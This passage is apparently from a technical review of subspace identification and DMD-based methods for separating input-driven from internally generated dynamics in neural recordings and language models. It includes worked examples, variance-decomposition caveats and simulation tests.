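If the state consists of n numbers, only n singular values differ from zero. The two-neuron example would have two nonzero singular values even though only one neuron is recorded, because predicting the future of x_o requires x_h, which can be worked out from past activity and inputs. With real data, noise keeps all the singular values above zero, so the researcher has to look for a point where they drop. *Spectral learning of Bernoulli linear dynamical systems models* (2023), which adapts N4SID to binary data, describes the usual approach of starting with long windows and then reducing the number of dimensions according to the singular values.

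For the regression, N4SID also needs the state one bin later. It gets this by moving the boundary between past and future forward by one bin and repeating the projection. The algorithm printed in *Non-asymptotic Error Analysis of Subspace Identification for Deterministic Systems* (2024) then solves

[x(t+1); y(t)] = [A B; C D] [x(t); u(t)]

for all time steps at once. The matrix D covers inputs that appear in the measurements within the same bin. The upper half of the equation is the DMDc regression again, but with the estimated state in place of the recorded activity. For the two neurons, A now has the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.8, and B describes a single input to a two-dimensional state, without the long tail of past inputs.

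Bakels and colleagues instead get A from Γ. Each block of Γ is the block above it multiplied by A, so comparing Γ without its first block to Γ without its last block gives A. This is the matrix form of dividing 0.648 by 0.72. They then estimate B and D in a separate regression.

### What the projections leave in

The direct regression on the states is the simplest version of N4SID. According to Van Overschee and De Moor, this version remains biased for systems with noise, even with unlimited data. They also describe a more complicated algorithm whose bias disappears as the amount of data grows.

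Subspace identification protects against noise in recordings of neurons, but not against a poor measurement of the input that drives them. Van Overschee and De Moor simulated a system with one state variable many times and compared three ways of estimating A. The approach behind N4SID was correct on average when they added noise only to the output, even if this noise was correlated over time, but not when they also added noise to the input.

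Correlated noise still affects the interpretation, because it has dynamics of its own. Van Overschee and De Moor point out that the eigenvalues of A in their model describe all the dynamics in the data, whether they come from the system, disturbances, the sensors or the devices that deliver the input. They see this as an advantage, since an engineer controlling a glass factory usually doesn't care where a slow fluctuation comes from. But a neuroscientist trying to separate internally driven from input-driven activity needs to know the source. If a slow disturbance from an unrecorded area enters the population, N4SID can estimate its persistence accurately and still include it in A, along with the population's own dynamics.

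Smoothing the rat recordings creates a similar problem, because past noise then predicts future noise and projecting onto the past no longer removes it. It would be safer to give N4SID unsmoothed counts. They are noisier, but their noise is closer to independent from bin to bin.

### Why the entries of A have no fixed meaning

The decomposition of O into Γ and X_f is not unique. For any invertible matrix T,

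Γ X_f = (Γ T)(T⁻¹ X_f)

so the states T⁻¹X_f fit the recording exactly as well as X_f. With these new states, A becomes T⁻¹AT, B becomes T⁻¹B, and C becomes CT.

In the two-neuron example, the original internal operator is

A = [0.5 0.5; 0 0.8]

with a semicolon between the rows. The zero means that the recorded neuron has no effect on the hidden one. If the state consists of the sum and the difference of the two activities instead, the same system has

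A = [0.9 −0.4; 0.1 0.4]

The zero is gone, so these numbers don't show how the neurons are connected. But both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.8, which don't depend on the choice of axes. The size of B depends on the unit used to measure the state. Halving that unit doubles every entry of B without changing the effect of any input on the recording.

According to Van Overschee and De Moor, in *Choice of basis in subspace identification*, the coordinates of a fitted model depend on the frequencies in the input and on weights that the user chooses. Two recordings of the same circuit can therefore give different matrices just because the stimuli differed. InputDSA aligns two systems with a rotation, which can't undo a change of coordinates that stretches some axes more than others. Some of the distance it measures between two recordings could thus come from their inputs, even if the internal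 dynamics were the same.

The weights are also the main difference between the common subspace algorithms. Van Overschee and De Moor show in *A Unifying Theorem for three Subspace System Identification Algorithms* that three methods with different origins are special cases of one scheme. The choice of weights would have little effect on the eigenvalues with unlimited data, but it can matter when data are limited and noisy, which may be why PO-MOESP and N4SID differed in the wrist experiment.

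### Conditions for a valid estimate

Huang and colleagues list three conditions for subspace identification. The state must be sufficiently excited, the input must be persistently exciting, and the input must not be a linear function of the state.

A state is sufficiently excited if it varies along all its dimensions during the recording. If a pattern of activity never occurs, we can't estimate its decay rate from the data. The pattern must also affect the recorded signals, so none of these methods can detect slow activity among unrecorded neurons that never influences the recorded ones.

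*N2SID* (2015) defines an input as persistently exciting of order s if its Hankel matrix with windows of s bins has full row rank, meaning that no input value within such a window is a fixed linear combination of the others. A constant input has order 1 because each value determines the next, and a single sine wave has order 2 because two values determine the third. N4SID needs an input of order 2i when it uses windows of i bins for the past and i for the future.

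The wrist movement in the experiment that Bakels and colleagues analysed contained at most 24 frequencies, so its order is at most 48 and the windows can be at most 24 bins long. With half-millisecond bins, the windows cover only 12 milliseconds of past and 12 of future. Random clicks have no such limit, because earlier clicks don't determine the next one, however many are included.

How the clicks are coded can reintroduce the limit. Thornhill's input contains both the running click difference and its change in each bin, so subtracting the change from the current difference gives exactly the previous bin's difference. This is harmless in a regression that uses one bin of input. But in N4SID, the first bin of future input therefore determines the last running difference of the past, so removing the effect of future inputs also removes part of the effect of past inputs. Using either signal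 alone would avoid this.

An example from Proctor and colleagues shows why the input must not be a linear function of the state. A state variable grows by half at each step if left alone, so its eigenvalue is 1.5. A controller measures the variable and subtracts its full value at each step. Starting from 4, the state is 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and the input is −4, −2, −1, −0.5. DMD estimates an eigenvalue of 0.5, so the unstable system looks stable. Proctor and colleagues recover the correct 1.5 by giving the method the true B, which lets it subtract the controller's effect before the regression.

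A researcher who doesn't know B can't do this. Any values with a − b = 0.5 fit the data perfectly, such as a = 1.5 with b = 1 or a = 0.5 with b = 0, and more data from the same controller would not help. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest solution, a = 0.25 and b = −0.25, which gets even the sign of the input's effect wrong.

Even an inexact linear relation between the state and the input makes the estimates less precise. At a correlation of 0.99, their variance is about 50 times what it would be with no correlation. Huang and colleagues allow feedback from the state to the input as long as it is nonlinear and the two are not collinear. *Fast Randomized Subspace System Identification for Large I/O Data* (2023) requires that there be no feedback from output to input. This stricter rule is safer for standard N4SID, because feedback can also carry past noise into the input and bias the estimates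 even when the state and input are not collinear.

### Adding nonlinear features

Neurons respond nonlinearly, so a linear model may miss much of their activity. To address this, Subspace DMDc, which Huang and colleagues introduce for InputDSA, applies N4SID to functions of the measurements instead of the measurements themselves. These functions can be polynomials, kernels, random features or the output of a neural network. The method builds on Subspace DMD, which removed noise by projecting onto past data but did not account for inputs.

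The idea is that a nonlinear system can become linear once the state includes the right extra variables. Take

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + x₁(t)²

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. But if the state includes z = x₁² as a third variable, then z(t+1) = 0.81 z(t), and all three equations are linear.

The enlarged system has the eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The last is 0.9 squared, so it doesn't represent an additional process. Many sets of polynomials also include a constant, which adds an eigenvalue of exactly 1 because a constant never decays. Researchers should therefore check which features a dominant eigenvalue close to 1 belongs to before interpreting it as persistence.

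Inputs limit this approach. If an input u(t) is added to x₁ in the example, the next value of z is

(0.9 x₁ + u)² = 0.81 x₁² + 1.8 x₁u + u²

Subspace DMDc can handle the last term because it can use nonlinear functions of the input too. It can't handle the middle term, which multiplies the input by the state, because the model can only add the two. Huang and colleagues name such multiplicative inputs as a limitation. So the added features don't help the model describe an animal that stops responding to clicks once it has decided.

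*The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) reports that linear models fitted with DMDc, even without extra features, have worked surprisingly well in controllers for strongly nonlinear systems. But such a controller makes a new prediction from the latest measurement at every step, so it can succeed with a model that is accurate only for a short time. Success in control is therefore not enough reason to trust the model's time constants.

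### Choosing and checking the settings

Subspace DMDc requires the researcher to choose a few numbers, including the number of delays, which sets how many past bins the method uses, and the rank r, which sets the size of the state. With too few delays, the past doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the state, and noise has more influence. With too many, the regression has to estimate many coefficients from the same data.

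Huang and colleagues choose both by testing predictions on held-out data. Their first measure, the mean absolute scaled error, puts the comparison with simple copying into a number:

MASE = (mean of |y(t) − ŷ(t)|) / (mean of |y(t) − y(t−1)|)

where ŷ(t) is the model's prediction, and a value below 1 means that the model does better. Their second measure, the Akaike information criterion, adds a penalty for complexity:

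AIC = ln(mean squared error) + 2(r² + 1)/N

where N is the number of predictions. With N = 1,000, going from rank 6 to rank 7 raises the penalty by 0.026, so the larger model is worth it only if it lowers the squared error by at least 2.6%. The r² in the formula is the number of entries in A, so the penalty doesn't count the entries of B. After finding a good combination, Huang and colleagues suggest lowering the rank until the prediction error rises sharply. They also note that a rank slightly above the true size of the state often gives a better estimate of A.

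They settled on 150 delays and rank 20 for the simulated systems with 20 state variables, 40 delays and rank 50 for artificial networks trained to follow a smell to its source, and 5 delays and rank 6 for the rat recordings.

Five bins of 50 milliseconds cover a quarter of a second. If unrecorded neurons had an eigenvalue of 0.8 per bin, as in the two-neuron example, an input's effect through them would still have about a third of its initial strength after five more bins. Whether this matters in the rats depends on how slow the unrecorded activity is, which nobody has measured. If repeating the analysis with more delays changed the eigenvalues, that would mean five were too few.

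The regression can also be regularised to keep weak patterns in the data from producing huge coefficients. The DMDc algorithm of Huang and colleagues does this by replacing the factor 1/σ in the pseudoinverse with σ/(σ² + λ), where σ is a singular value and λ is a small positive number. With λ = 1, the factor barely changes for a strong pattern with σ = 10, but falls from 10 to about 0.1 for a weak one with σ = 0.1. Regularisation makes the estimate more stable but shrinks it, so a slow pattern that is faint in the recording can appear to decay quickly.

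Their subspace algorithm uses λ in the step that removes future inputs, where it has a different effect. If λ equals the squared singular value of an input pattern, half of that pattern's amplitude remains in the data. Too much regularisation in this step therefore brings back the error caused by the missing input.

Predictions one step ahead are a poor test of whether the split between A and B is right. In the first example, the model without an input had an eigenvalue of 0.974 instead of 0.6, yet its MASE would be 0.993, which narrowly passes the test. Predictions several steps ahead are a stricter test. In the two-neuron example, the fit without delays gave A = 0.93, which implies a correlation of 0.69 between activity five steps apart. The actual correlation is 0.45, so a comparison over five steps would reveal the error.

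## Dividing the variance of the next state between past state and input

The eigenvalues of A show how quickly patterns of activity fade, but not how much of the recorded activity those patterns account for. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* therefore also divides the variance of the next state between the past state and the input. The division uses R², the fraction of variance that a regression explains:

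R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (total variance)

If R²(next | input) stands for the result of predicting the next state from the input alone, the two shares introduced earlier are

input share = R²(next | input)

autonomous share = R²(next | state, input) − R²(next | input)

Suppose the clicks alone explain 30% of the variance of the next state, and the clicks and the present state together explain 75%. The input share is then 30%, the autonomous share is the 45% that the present state adds, and neither predictor explains the remaining 25%. Thornhill would label this system autonomous-dominated because its autonomous share is larger than its input share.

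### Variance that either predictor could explain

A third regression, which the definitions don't use, predicts the next state from the present state alone. If it explains 60% of the variance and the clicks alone explain 30%, the sum is 90%. But the two predictors together explain only 75%, so 15% of the variance can be predicted from either one. This overlap arises when the state and the input are correlated.

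Researchers who predict brain activity from several descriptions of a stimulus often report the overlap separately. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, analysed brain scans of seven people listening to stories. They predicted the activity from the hidden states of a language model, LLaMA2-7B, and from scores for 65 properties of meaning, such as whether a word has to do with faces or music. Applied to the state and the input, their formulas are

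unique to the state = R²(next | state, input) − R²(next | input)

unique to the input = R²(next | state, input) − R²(next | state)

shared = R²(next | state) + R²(next | input) − R²(next | state, input)

In the click example, these three parts are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15. The autonomous share is the part unique to the state, and the input share is the part unique to the input plus the shared part.

Two predictors can share most of the variance they explain. In Kolling and Toneva's data, the language model alone explained 0.039 of the variance, the meaning scores alone explained 0.028, and the two together still explained 0.039. The scores therefore account for 0.028 if they enter the regression first, but only 0.0007 if they enter second.

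A slow input has the same effect on a division between state and input. In the earlier example of a missing input, the next state was 0.6 times the present one plus an input that kept 90% of its value from step to step. There the state alone explains 95% of the variance, the input alone explains 90%, and together they explain all of it. The overlap is 85%, and the result depends almost entirely on what happens to it:

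| Treatment of the overlap | Past state | Input |
|---|---|---|
| All to the input (the two shares defined above) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| All to the state | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Half to each | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Left out | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The third row corresponds to Shapley values, which average a predictor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the predictors to the regression. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) mentions them as an alternative to subtraction.

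The rows describe the same fit, so no amount of data could determine which one is right. Assigning the overlap to the input is a cautious choice for showing that the past state matters at all. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to test whether a vision model's decoder explains anything in brain responses that its encoder does not.

But the labels compare an input share that includes the overlap with a state share that excludes it, which makes "input-dominated" easier to reach. In the slow-input example, the state's unique part is about twice the input's, yet the label is input-dominated by a wide margin. An input-dominated label may therefore depend on how the overlap is counted, whereas a system labeled autonomous-dominated gets that label even with the overlap counted toward the input. Thornhill labels the language models input-dominated, but the two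 published shares aren't enough to tell whether that label depends on the overlap.

The overlap can be negative. Let x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t), where u(t) is −0.4 x(t) plus a random number, so the input tends to push against the present state. If the state has variance 1 and the random numbers have variance 0.75, the state alone explains 25% of the next state's variance and the input alone explains 33%, but together they explain 100%. Statisticians call this suppression. Each predictor hides part of the other's effect until both are in the regression. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that suppression can inflate estimates of unique variance, and the autonomous share is such an estimate.

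### Granger autonomy

The idea behind the autonomous share predates its use on neural populations. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, Anil Seth (2010) proposed calling a variable autonomous to the extent that its own past improves predictions of its future over those made from external variables alone. He applied this measure, G-autonomy, to simulated predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy.

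G-autonomy reverses the order of regressions in Granger causality, a method from econometrics. To test whether Y Granger-causes X, a researcher first predicts X from its own past and then adds the past of Y. For G-autonomy, the external variables go in first and X's own past second. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, extended the measure to groups of variables:

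G-autonomy = ln( |Σ| / |Σ′| )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the prediction errors with the external variables alone, Σ′ is the same matrix after adding the group's own past, and the bars denote the determinant. With one state variable and one past step, this becomes

G-autonomy = ln[ (1 − input share) / (1 − input share − autonomous share) ]

G-autonomy depends on the ratio of the error variances without and with the past state, while the autonomous share depends on their difference. For example, one system might have an input share of 0.10 and an autonomous share of 0.45, and another might have 0.80 and 0.10. In both, adding the past state halves the error variance left after using the input, so G-autonomy is ln 2, or 0.69. Under Thornhill's rule, the first would be autonomous-dominated and the second input-dominated.

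*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes a related procedure for brain scans, which first removes everything one predictor explains from both the brain activity and the other predictor. If the result is scored against the remaining variance, this procedure would also give 0.5 for both systems. Papers that report "unique variance" may therefore use different denominators.

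Barrett and colleagues also allow several past steps of the external variables, while Thornhill's shares use only the input at the present step, and this changes what autonomy means. In the earlier noise-free system x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t), the latest input explained 19% of the variance and the past state the rest. The last ten inputs together explain 88%, which leaves 12% for the past state, and this remainder shrinks toward zero as more past inputs are included. With a short input history, the past state's share therefore measures how much activity the population carries forward, whatever started it, while with a long history it includes only activity that the known input did not start. Both measures are reasonable, but a researcher who wants to know whether activity "comes from inside" probably means the second.

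For several state variables, the determinant is better than the sum of the error variances because its result does not depend on how the variables are scaled. Suppose a population has a slow component with variance 1, and the component's own past explains 81% of that variance. It also has a fast component with variance 9, of which the component's own past explains 9%. Adding up the variances gives an autonomous share of 0.16. If the researcher first rescales both components to the same variance, as many do before a regression, the share becomes 0.45.

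The result also depends on how variables are grouped. Barrett and colleagues point out that an autonomous variable no longer appears autonomous once the data include an exact copy of it, because the copy predicts it as well as its own past does, and the two are then autonomous only as a pair. Similarly, two groups of recorded neurons with nearly the same activity could each look input-driven if the analyst treated the other group as external.

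### Gain and step length

For a single state variable, the shares follow from the gain, the factor a in x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t). If the input is white, meaning independent from step to step, it is uncorrelated with the present state, and the variances add:

Var(x) = a² Var(x) + Var(u)

Dividing by Var(x) gives an autonomous share of a² and an input share of 1 − a². At a gain of 0.5, the shares are 0.25 and 0.75. They are equal at a gain of 0.71, where the time constant is 2.9 steps. Calling this system "autonomous-dominated" therefore means only that its activity decays with a time constant longer than 2.9 steps.

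Now suppose the gain is 0.6 and half of the input's variance comes from independent white noise that the researcher did not record. The autonomous share is still 0.36, but the input share falls from 0.64 to 0.32, so the label changes to autonomous-dominated even though the system is the same. This is a concern for cortex, where the task variables available as inputs explain about a tenth of the variance or less and are surely only part of what drives the neurons.

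The label also depends on the length of a time step. A system that keeps half of its activity over 50 milliseconds has a gain of 0.5 at that step length. Over 12.5 milliseconds it keeps the fourth root of 0.5, which is 0.84. If the researcher knows the input in each 12.5-millisecond bin, the shares are

| Time step | Gain | Autonomous share | Input share | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 72 ms |
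| 25 ms | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 72 ms |
| 12.5 ms | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 72 ms |

With shorter steps, less new input arrives between one state and the next, and more of the next state carries over from the present one. As the step length approaches zero, the autonomous share approaches 1 for any system of this kind. The top row assumes that the regression receives the four 12.5-millisecond inputs separately. Summing them into one count per 50-millisecond bin, as an analysis of clicks normally would, lowers the input share slightly, to 0.72, because late clicks have had less time to fade than early ones.

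Huang and colleagues used 50-millisecond bins for the click recordings and Thornhill used 25-millisecond bins, so this system would have been clearly input-dominated in one analysis and on the border in the other. Granger causality also depends on the sampling rate, as Seth, Chorley and Barnett (2013) found in *Granger causality analysis of fMRI BOLD signals is invariant to hemodynamic confound but not downsampling*. Using the same bins solves the problem for two brain recordings, but comparing a brain with a language model is harder because a token position has no length in milliseconds. Thornhill compares only the labels, not the sizes of the shares, but the labels also depend on the step length.

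### Unmeasured inputs and chance fits

An unrecorded input can produce a large autonomous share in a system with no internal dynamics. Let x(t+1) = s(t), so that the state copies a signal s from another brain area and A is zero. Suppose the signal's values at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9. The state has the same correlation, so its present value explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variance of its next value. If the recorded input is unrelated to s, the input share is zero and the autonomous share is 0.81. If s were recorded and included as an input, the input share would be 1 and the autonomous share would be zero.

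Measuring s imperfectly solves only part of the problem. If the researcher records s plus independent noise of the same variance, the input share is 0.50 and the autonomous share is still 0.34. The past state improves the prediction because it contains an earlier, clean copy of the signal, which the regression combines with the noisy current measurement.

Barrett and colleagues describe a "partial" version of Granger causality that uses correlations between prediction errors to correct for unmeasured influences. The correction works only if those influences affect all the variables in the model to about the same degree. In the click task, a signal from the thalamus to the frontal cortex doesn't meet this condition, because it affects the neurons but not the clicks.

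Chance can also inflate the shares. In a regression with a constant, p irrelevant predictors explain on average a fraction p/(n − 1) of the variance of n independent data points. With 11 data points, eight irrelevant predictors explain 80% of the variance on average, and ten fit the data perfectly, even if they are random numbers. With 440 data points, eight explain about 2%.

In the language-model analysis, the input has eight components. The last 12 token positions of one text contain 11 transitions, and 40 texts contain 440. If each text were fitted separately and the state also had eight components, the 16 predictors would fit the 11 transitions perfectly. Pure noise would then give an input share of 0.80 and an autonomous share of 0.20, with the input share larger only because the input enters the regression first. Pooling 40 texts would reduce both chance shares to about 0.02. They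 would be somewhat larger if neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, because the 440 transitions then contain less independent information.

The usual protection is cross-validation, which estimates the coefficients on one part of the data and computes R² on another. The parts have to be far enough apart, because if single time bins were assigned at random, most test bins would have nearly identical neighbours in the training data. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, avoided this by cutting a 30-minute recording into five continuous stretches and testing on each in turn. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* does not split any story between training and test data. The equivalent would be to hold out whole trials for the rats and whole texts for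 the language models.

R² can be negative on held-out data, when the regression predicts worse than the average does. Shimizu and colleagues set negative values to zero. If R² is −0.10 for the input alone and 0.30 for the input and state together, the autonomous share is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40 without this step and 0.30 − 0 = 0.30 with it.

Slow signals can still resemble each other by chance in a short test stretch. Kolling and Toneva therefore shuffle the data in blocks 1,000 times, which breaks the match between predictions and responses but keeps the slow fluctuations within each block. They count a share as significant only if it exceeds what the shuffled data produce. Neither held-out testing nor shuffling corrects for an unrecorded input. The signal s is just as predictable in held-out data, so the autonomous share in that example would still be 0.81.

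### Input strength and the dominant eigenvalue

When a population has several patterns that don't affect each other, and the input and noise are white, the autonomous share is an average over the patterns:

autonomous share = (λ₁² V₁ + λ₂² V₂ + …) / (V₁ + V₂ + …)

where λ is a pattern's eigenvalue and V its variance. The dominant eigenvalue is just the largest λ. The two measures therefore disagree when the slowest pattern is faint, as in the earlier example of a slow pattern that made up 2% of the activity. They also disagree for the feedforward chain described earlier, where the formula doesn't apply because each stage affects the next.

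The formula also shows why a change in the response to input can look like a change in autonomy. Suppose internal noise drives a slow pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 and a variance of 1, and clicks drive a fast pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.3 and a variance of 0.5. The autonomous share is 0.57 and the input share is 0.30. In a second condition, the population responds twice as strongly to each click, which quadruples the variance of the fast pattern. The autonomous share drops to 0.33 and the input share rises to 0.61. A researcher could easily conclude that the population had become less autonomous, although A and its dominant eigenvalue of 0.9 have not changed.

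With a single pattern and white input, the autonomous share stays at a² however strong the input is, but with a slow input it varies with the input's strength. In the system with a gain of 0.6, the autonomous share would be 0.36 if white internal noise produced all the activity, 0.10 if the slow input produced all of it, and somewhere in between for a mixture.

With measurement noise, a stronger input can also raise the autonomous share. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.9, noise that makes up 20% of the measured variance lowers the share to 0.52, from 0.81 without noise. Doubling the size of the input makes the state larger relative to the noise, and the share rises to 0.72. Because a stronger input can either lower or raise the share, the direction of a difference between two conditions is not enough to identify its cause.

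Thornhill found the problem in a simulation in which two conditions had the same internal dynamics but different input strengths, and the autonomous share still differed between them. The dominant eigenvalue did not differ, so Thornhill uses it as a second measure when comparing conditions in orbitofrontal cortex. This check depends on the estimation method. In the example with measurement noise, ordinary regression would give an eigenvalue of 0.72 with the weaker input and 0.85 with the stronger one, which would seem to confirm a change in autonomy that had not happened. Subspace identification is designed to remove this error.

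## Testing the methods on systems whose answer is known

Researchers can test whether subspace identification removes these errors by applying it to simulated data. They choose A and B, generate data, hide part of it from the method, and compare the estimates with the true values. No brain recording allows this comparison. But success in simulation is evidence about brains only if the simulation resembles a recording, and the published tests differ a lot in how close that resemblance is.

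### Two internal operators crossed with two input operators

Huang and colleagues used the four simulated systems described earlier to test their method with the correct input, before they corrupted it. Systems 1 and 2 share one internal operator, and systems 3 and 4 share the other. Systems 1 and 3 share one input operator, and systems 2 and 4 share the other. A method that separates internal dynamics from input should therefore group system 1 with system 2 when it compares A, and with system 3 when it compares B. The equations are

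x(t+1) = A [x(t) + 0.1 F tanh(x(t))] + B [u(t) + tanh(u(t))]

y(t) = the first two entries of x(t), plus noise

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and F restricts the nonlinear term to the two observed variables. The two internal operators have dominant eigenvalues of 0.92 and 0.82, which correspond to time constants of 12 and 5 steps. The input is noise that varies slowly. Each of the 16 datasets has 5,000 steps, its own input and its own starting state.

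The silhouette score measures how well the datasets form the correct groups. For each dataset, let a be its average distance to the other datasets with the same operator, and b its average distance to the datasets with the other operator. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all datasets. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no grouping. In the sample case, the scores were:

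| Method | Grouping by internal operator | Grouping by input operator |
|---|---|---|
| DMD | 0.60 | does not estimate B |
| DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Subspace DMDc also separated the groups best across 100 random draws of the operators.

A score of 0.94 means that distances within a group are roughly 6% of the distances between groups. For 0.60 they are about 40%, and for 0.19 about 81%. Huang and colleagues point out that groups can be perfectly separated even at a score near 0.7, so even plain DMD did fairly well on the internal operators. DMDc clearly failed on input, where it scored 0.19. All three methods used past bins, which in DMDc mix the dynamics of the 18 hidden variables into the estimate of B, as in the two-neuron example.

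They then varied the number of state variables from 2 to 1,000, always observing two of them, and repeated the test with 20 random draws at each size. Every method's scores for internal operators declined gradually as the number of variables grew, with subspace DMDc scoring highest. For input operators, subspace DMDc did well at every size, but DMDc was never reliable.

These systems are much easier to analyse than brain recordings, even though only two of their 1,000 variables are observed. They are nearly linear, because the tanh term changes the two observed variables by at most 10% and does not change the hidden ones. The method was also given the exact input and 5,000 uninterrupted steps with little measurement noise, whereas Thornhill uses windows of 200 milliseconds around the moment of commitment, or eight bins per trial. The two input operators also differed in scale, so the strength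 of the response may have helped to tell them apart.

Grouping, like ranking, can be correct even when the eigenvalues are wrong. All 16 datasets had the same kind of slow input, so plain DMD may have scored as well as it did because its errors raised every eigenvalue by a similar amount.

### Recovering a known gain

Thornhill tested the eigenvalue itself. The simulated systems in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* are linear, have a true dominant eigenvalue (or gain) of 0.60, 0.80 or 0.95, and receive exogenous input at four strengths. For the lowest gain, the estimates were:

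| Input strength | N4SID | Plain DMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.626 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.642 |
| 2.0 | 0.600 | 0.671 |

At the higher gains, N4SID returned 0.800 and 0.950 at every input strength. All its estimates were within 0.002 of the truth.

With 25-millisecond steps, the drift in the DMD column lengthens the time constant from 49 to 63 milliseconds. A researcher who used DMD to compare weakly and strongly driven conditions would wrongly conclude that persistence had changed. Omitting an input biases the estimate of A only if the input is correlated with the present state, so the simulated input was presumably correlated over time, even though the system's state did not influence it.

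The comparison is somewhat unfair to regression, because plain DMD doesn't receive the input. DMDc does, and with an exact input, a fully observed state and no measurement noise, it would also have recovered the gain. The result shows that N4SID works when its assumptions hold, which is a minimum requirement. When the input depended on the state, N4SID's eigenvalue estimate became unreliable too, which is a general problem with closed loops.

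### Expected shares in echo-state networks

A harder test uses networks that are nonlinear throughout. An echo-state network has many units with fixed random connections, and researchers usually train only the weights that read out its activity. *Structural and dynamical strategies to prevent runaway excitation in reservoir computing* explains that the network's state should eventually depend on its recent input and not on its initial state. Designers often ensure this by limiting the spectral radius of the connection matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue magnitude.

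Thornhill's networks follow a model from Schubert and Gros (2021), in *Local Homeostatic Regulation of the Spectral Radius of Echo-State Networks*. With a common gain a and no bias terms, it is

xᵢ(t) = a Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t−1) + Iᵢ(t)

yᵢ(t) = tanh(xᵢ(t))

Here xᵢ is the unit's "membrane potential", yᵢ is its activity, and W contains the connection weights. The first term in the upper equation is what the unit receives from the rest of the network, and I is what it receives from outside. Thornhill treats x as the state and I as the input, so the correct shares are the fractions of the variance of x due to each of these two terms.

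A mean-field theory predicts these shares without simulating the network. Each unit adds up signals from many others. If those signals are only weakly correlated, their sum behaves like Gaussian noise with variance R²v, where R is the spectral radius of aW and v is the variance of the activity y. The variance of x is then R²v + s², where s² is the variance of the external input. But v also depends on the variance of x, because y is the tanh of x. Schubert and Gros use an approximation for this dependence:

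v = 1 − 1/√(1 + 2R²v + 2s²)

Solving the equation for v, which appears on both sides, gives v = 0.315 when R = 1 and s² = 0.25. The network then contributes 0.315 to the variance of x and the external input contributes 0.25, so their expected shares are 56% and 44%.

Thornhill wrote down predictions before writing the analysis code, then simulated every combination of six gains and six input strengths. Thornhill ran each combination twice, once with a separate input for each unit and once with the same input for all units, for 72 cases in total. In the 36 cases with separate inputs, the estimated input share was always within 0.056 of the theoretical value, and in 35 of them it was within the 0.05 margin set in advance.

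The comparison with the theory mostly tests the theory rather than the method, as the preprint acknowledges. The input is added to the next state and is also the predictor in the regression, so the regression should recover the input's share almost automatically. Its estimate was within 0.032 of the actual share in all 72 cases.

The theory is also less accurate when all units receive the same binary signal. Schubert and Gros had a related problem with a rule that lets each unit adjust its gain until the network reaches a target spectral radius. The rule worked well with independent Gaussian inputs but overshot the target with binary inputs from a single source. In such cases, the simulated network is a better standard than the theory. A sound that reaches many neurons at once is more like this shared input than like independent noise.

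The recurrent share is a better test of the linear method. A linear model replaces the tanh curve with a straight line, and whatever the line misses counts as unexplained. The estimated recurrent share was therefore too low by up to 0.045, and the shortfall grew with the variance of the activity. This error is small for networks where many units are close to their limits.

The estimated eigenvalue was also accurate. Its expected value depends on the average slope of the tanh curve as well as the spectral radius of the connections, because a small change in a unit's potential passes almost fully to the other units when the unit is on the steep part of the curve, and hardly at all when it is near saturation. The average slope is 1 − v, or about 0.69 in the example, so a network with a spectral radius of 1 should have a dominant eigenvalue of about 0.69. N4SID, applied to the full state, came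 within 0.035 of the expected value in all 30 cases that Thornhill tested, including some with a spectral radius above 1.

In a nonlinear network, then, input can change persistence without any change in the connections. If s² in the example rises from 0.25 to 1, v rises to 0.5, and the expected eigenvalue falls from 0.69 to 0.50. An N4SID estimate that showed this drop would be correct, since activity fades faster, but it would be a mistake to infer that the connections had changed. The invariance to input strength in the linear test doesn't hold for networks like these.

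### What happens after reduction to eight components

The tests so far used every unit in the network. Thornhill also reduced the same networks to eight principal components, which made the eigenvalue unreliable, especially when the units shared a low-dimensional input.

The eigenvalue's failure in this simulation matters more for the rat recordings than any of the successes, because this simulation most resembles the data. The analysis of the click task also reduces the population to eight components, and its input consists of two signals that are the same for all neurons.

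The variance shares also changed. With independent inputs, the input share was lower than in the full network by a median of 0.23. One likely reason is that principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance. If every direction receives input with a variance of 0.25, the input accounts for half the variance in a direction with a total variance of 0.5, but only a quarter in a direction where the network amplifies activity to a variance of 1. The analysis keeps the amplified direction, which would make the network look more autonomous than it is.

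The labels were more reliable than the shares. In 70 of the 72 cases, the reduced network had the same label (input-dominated or autonomous-dominated) as the full one. A large error can leave the label unchanged when the two shares are far apart. This supports using the labels for systems where one share is clearly larger, but an error of 0.23 is too large to treat the shares themselves as measurements.

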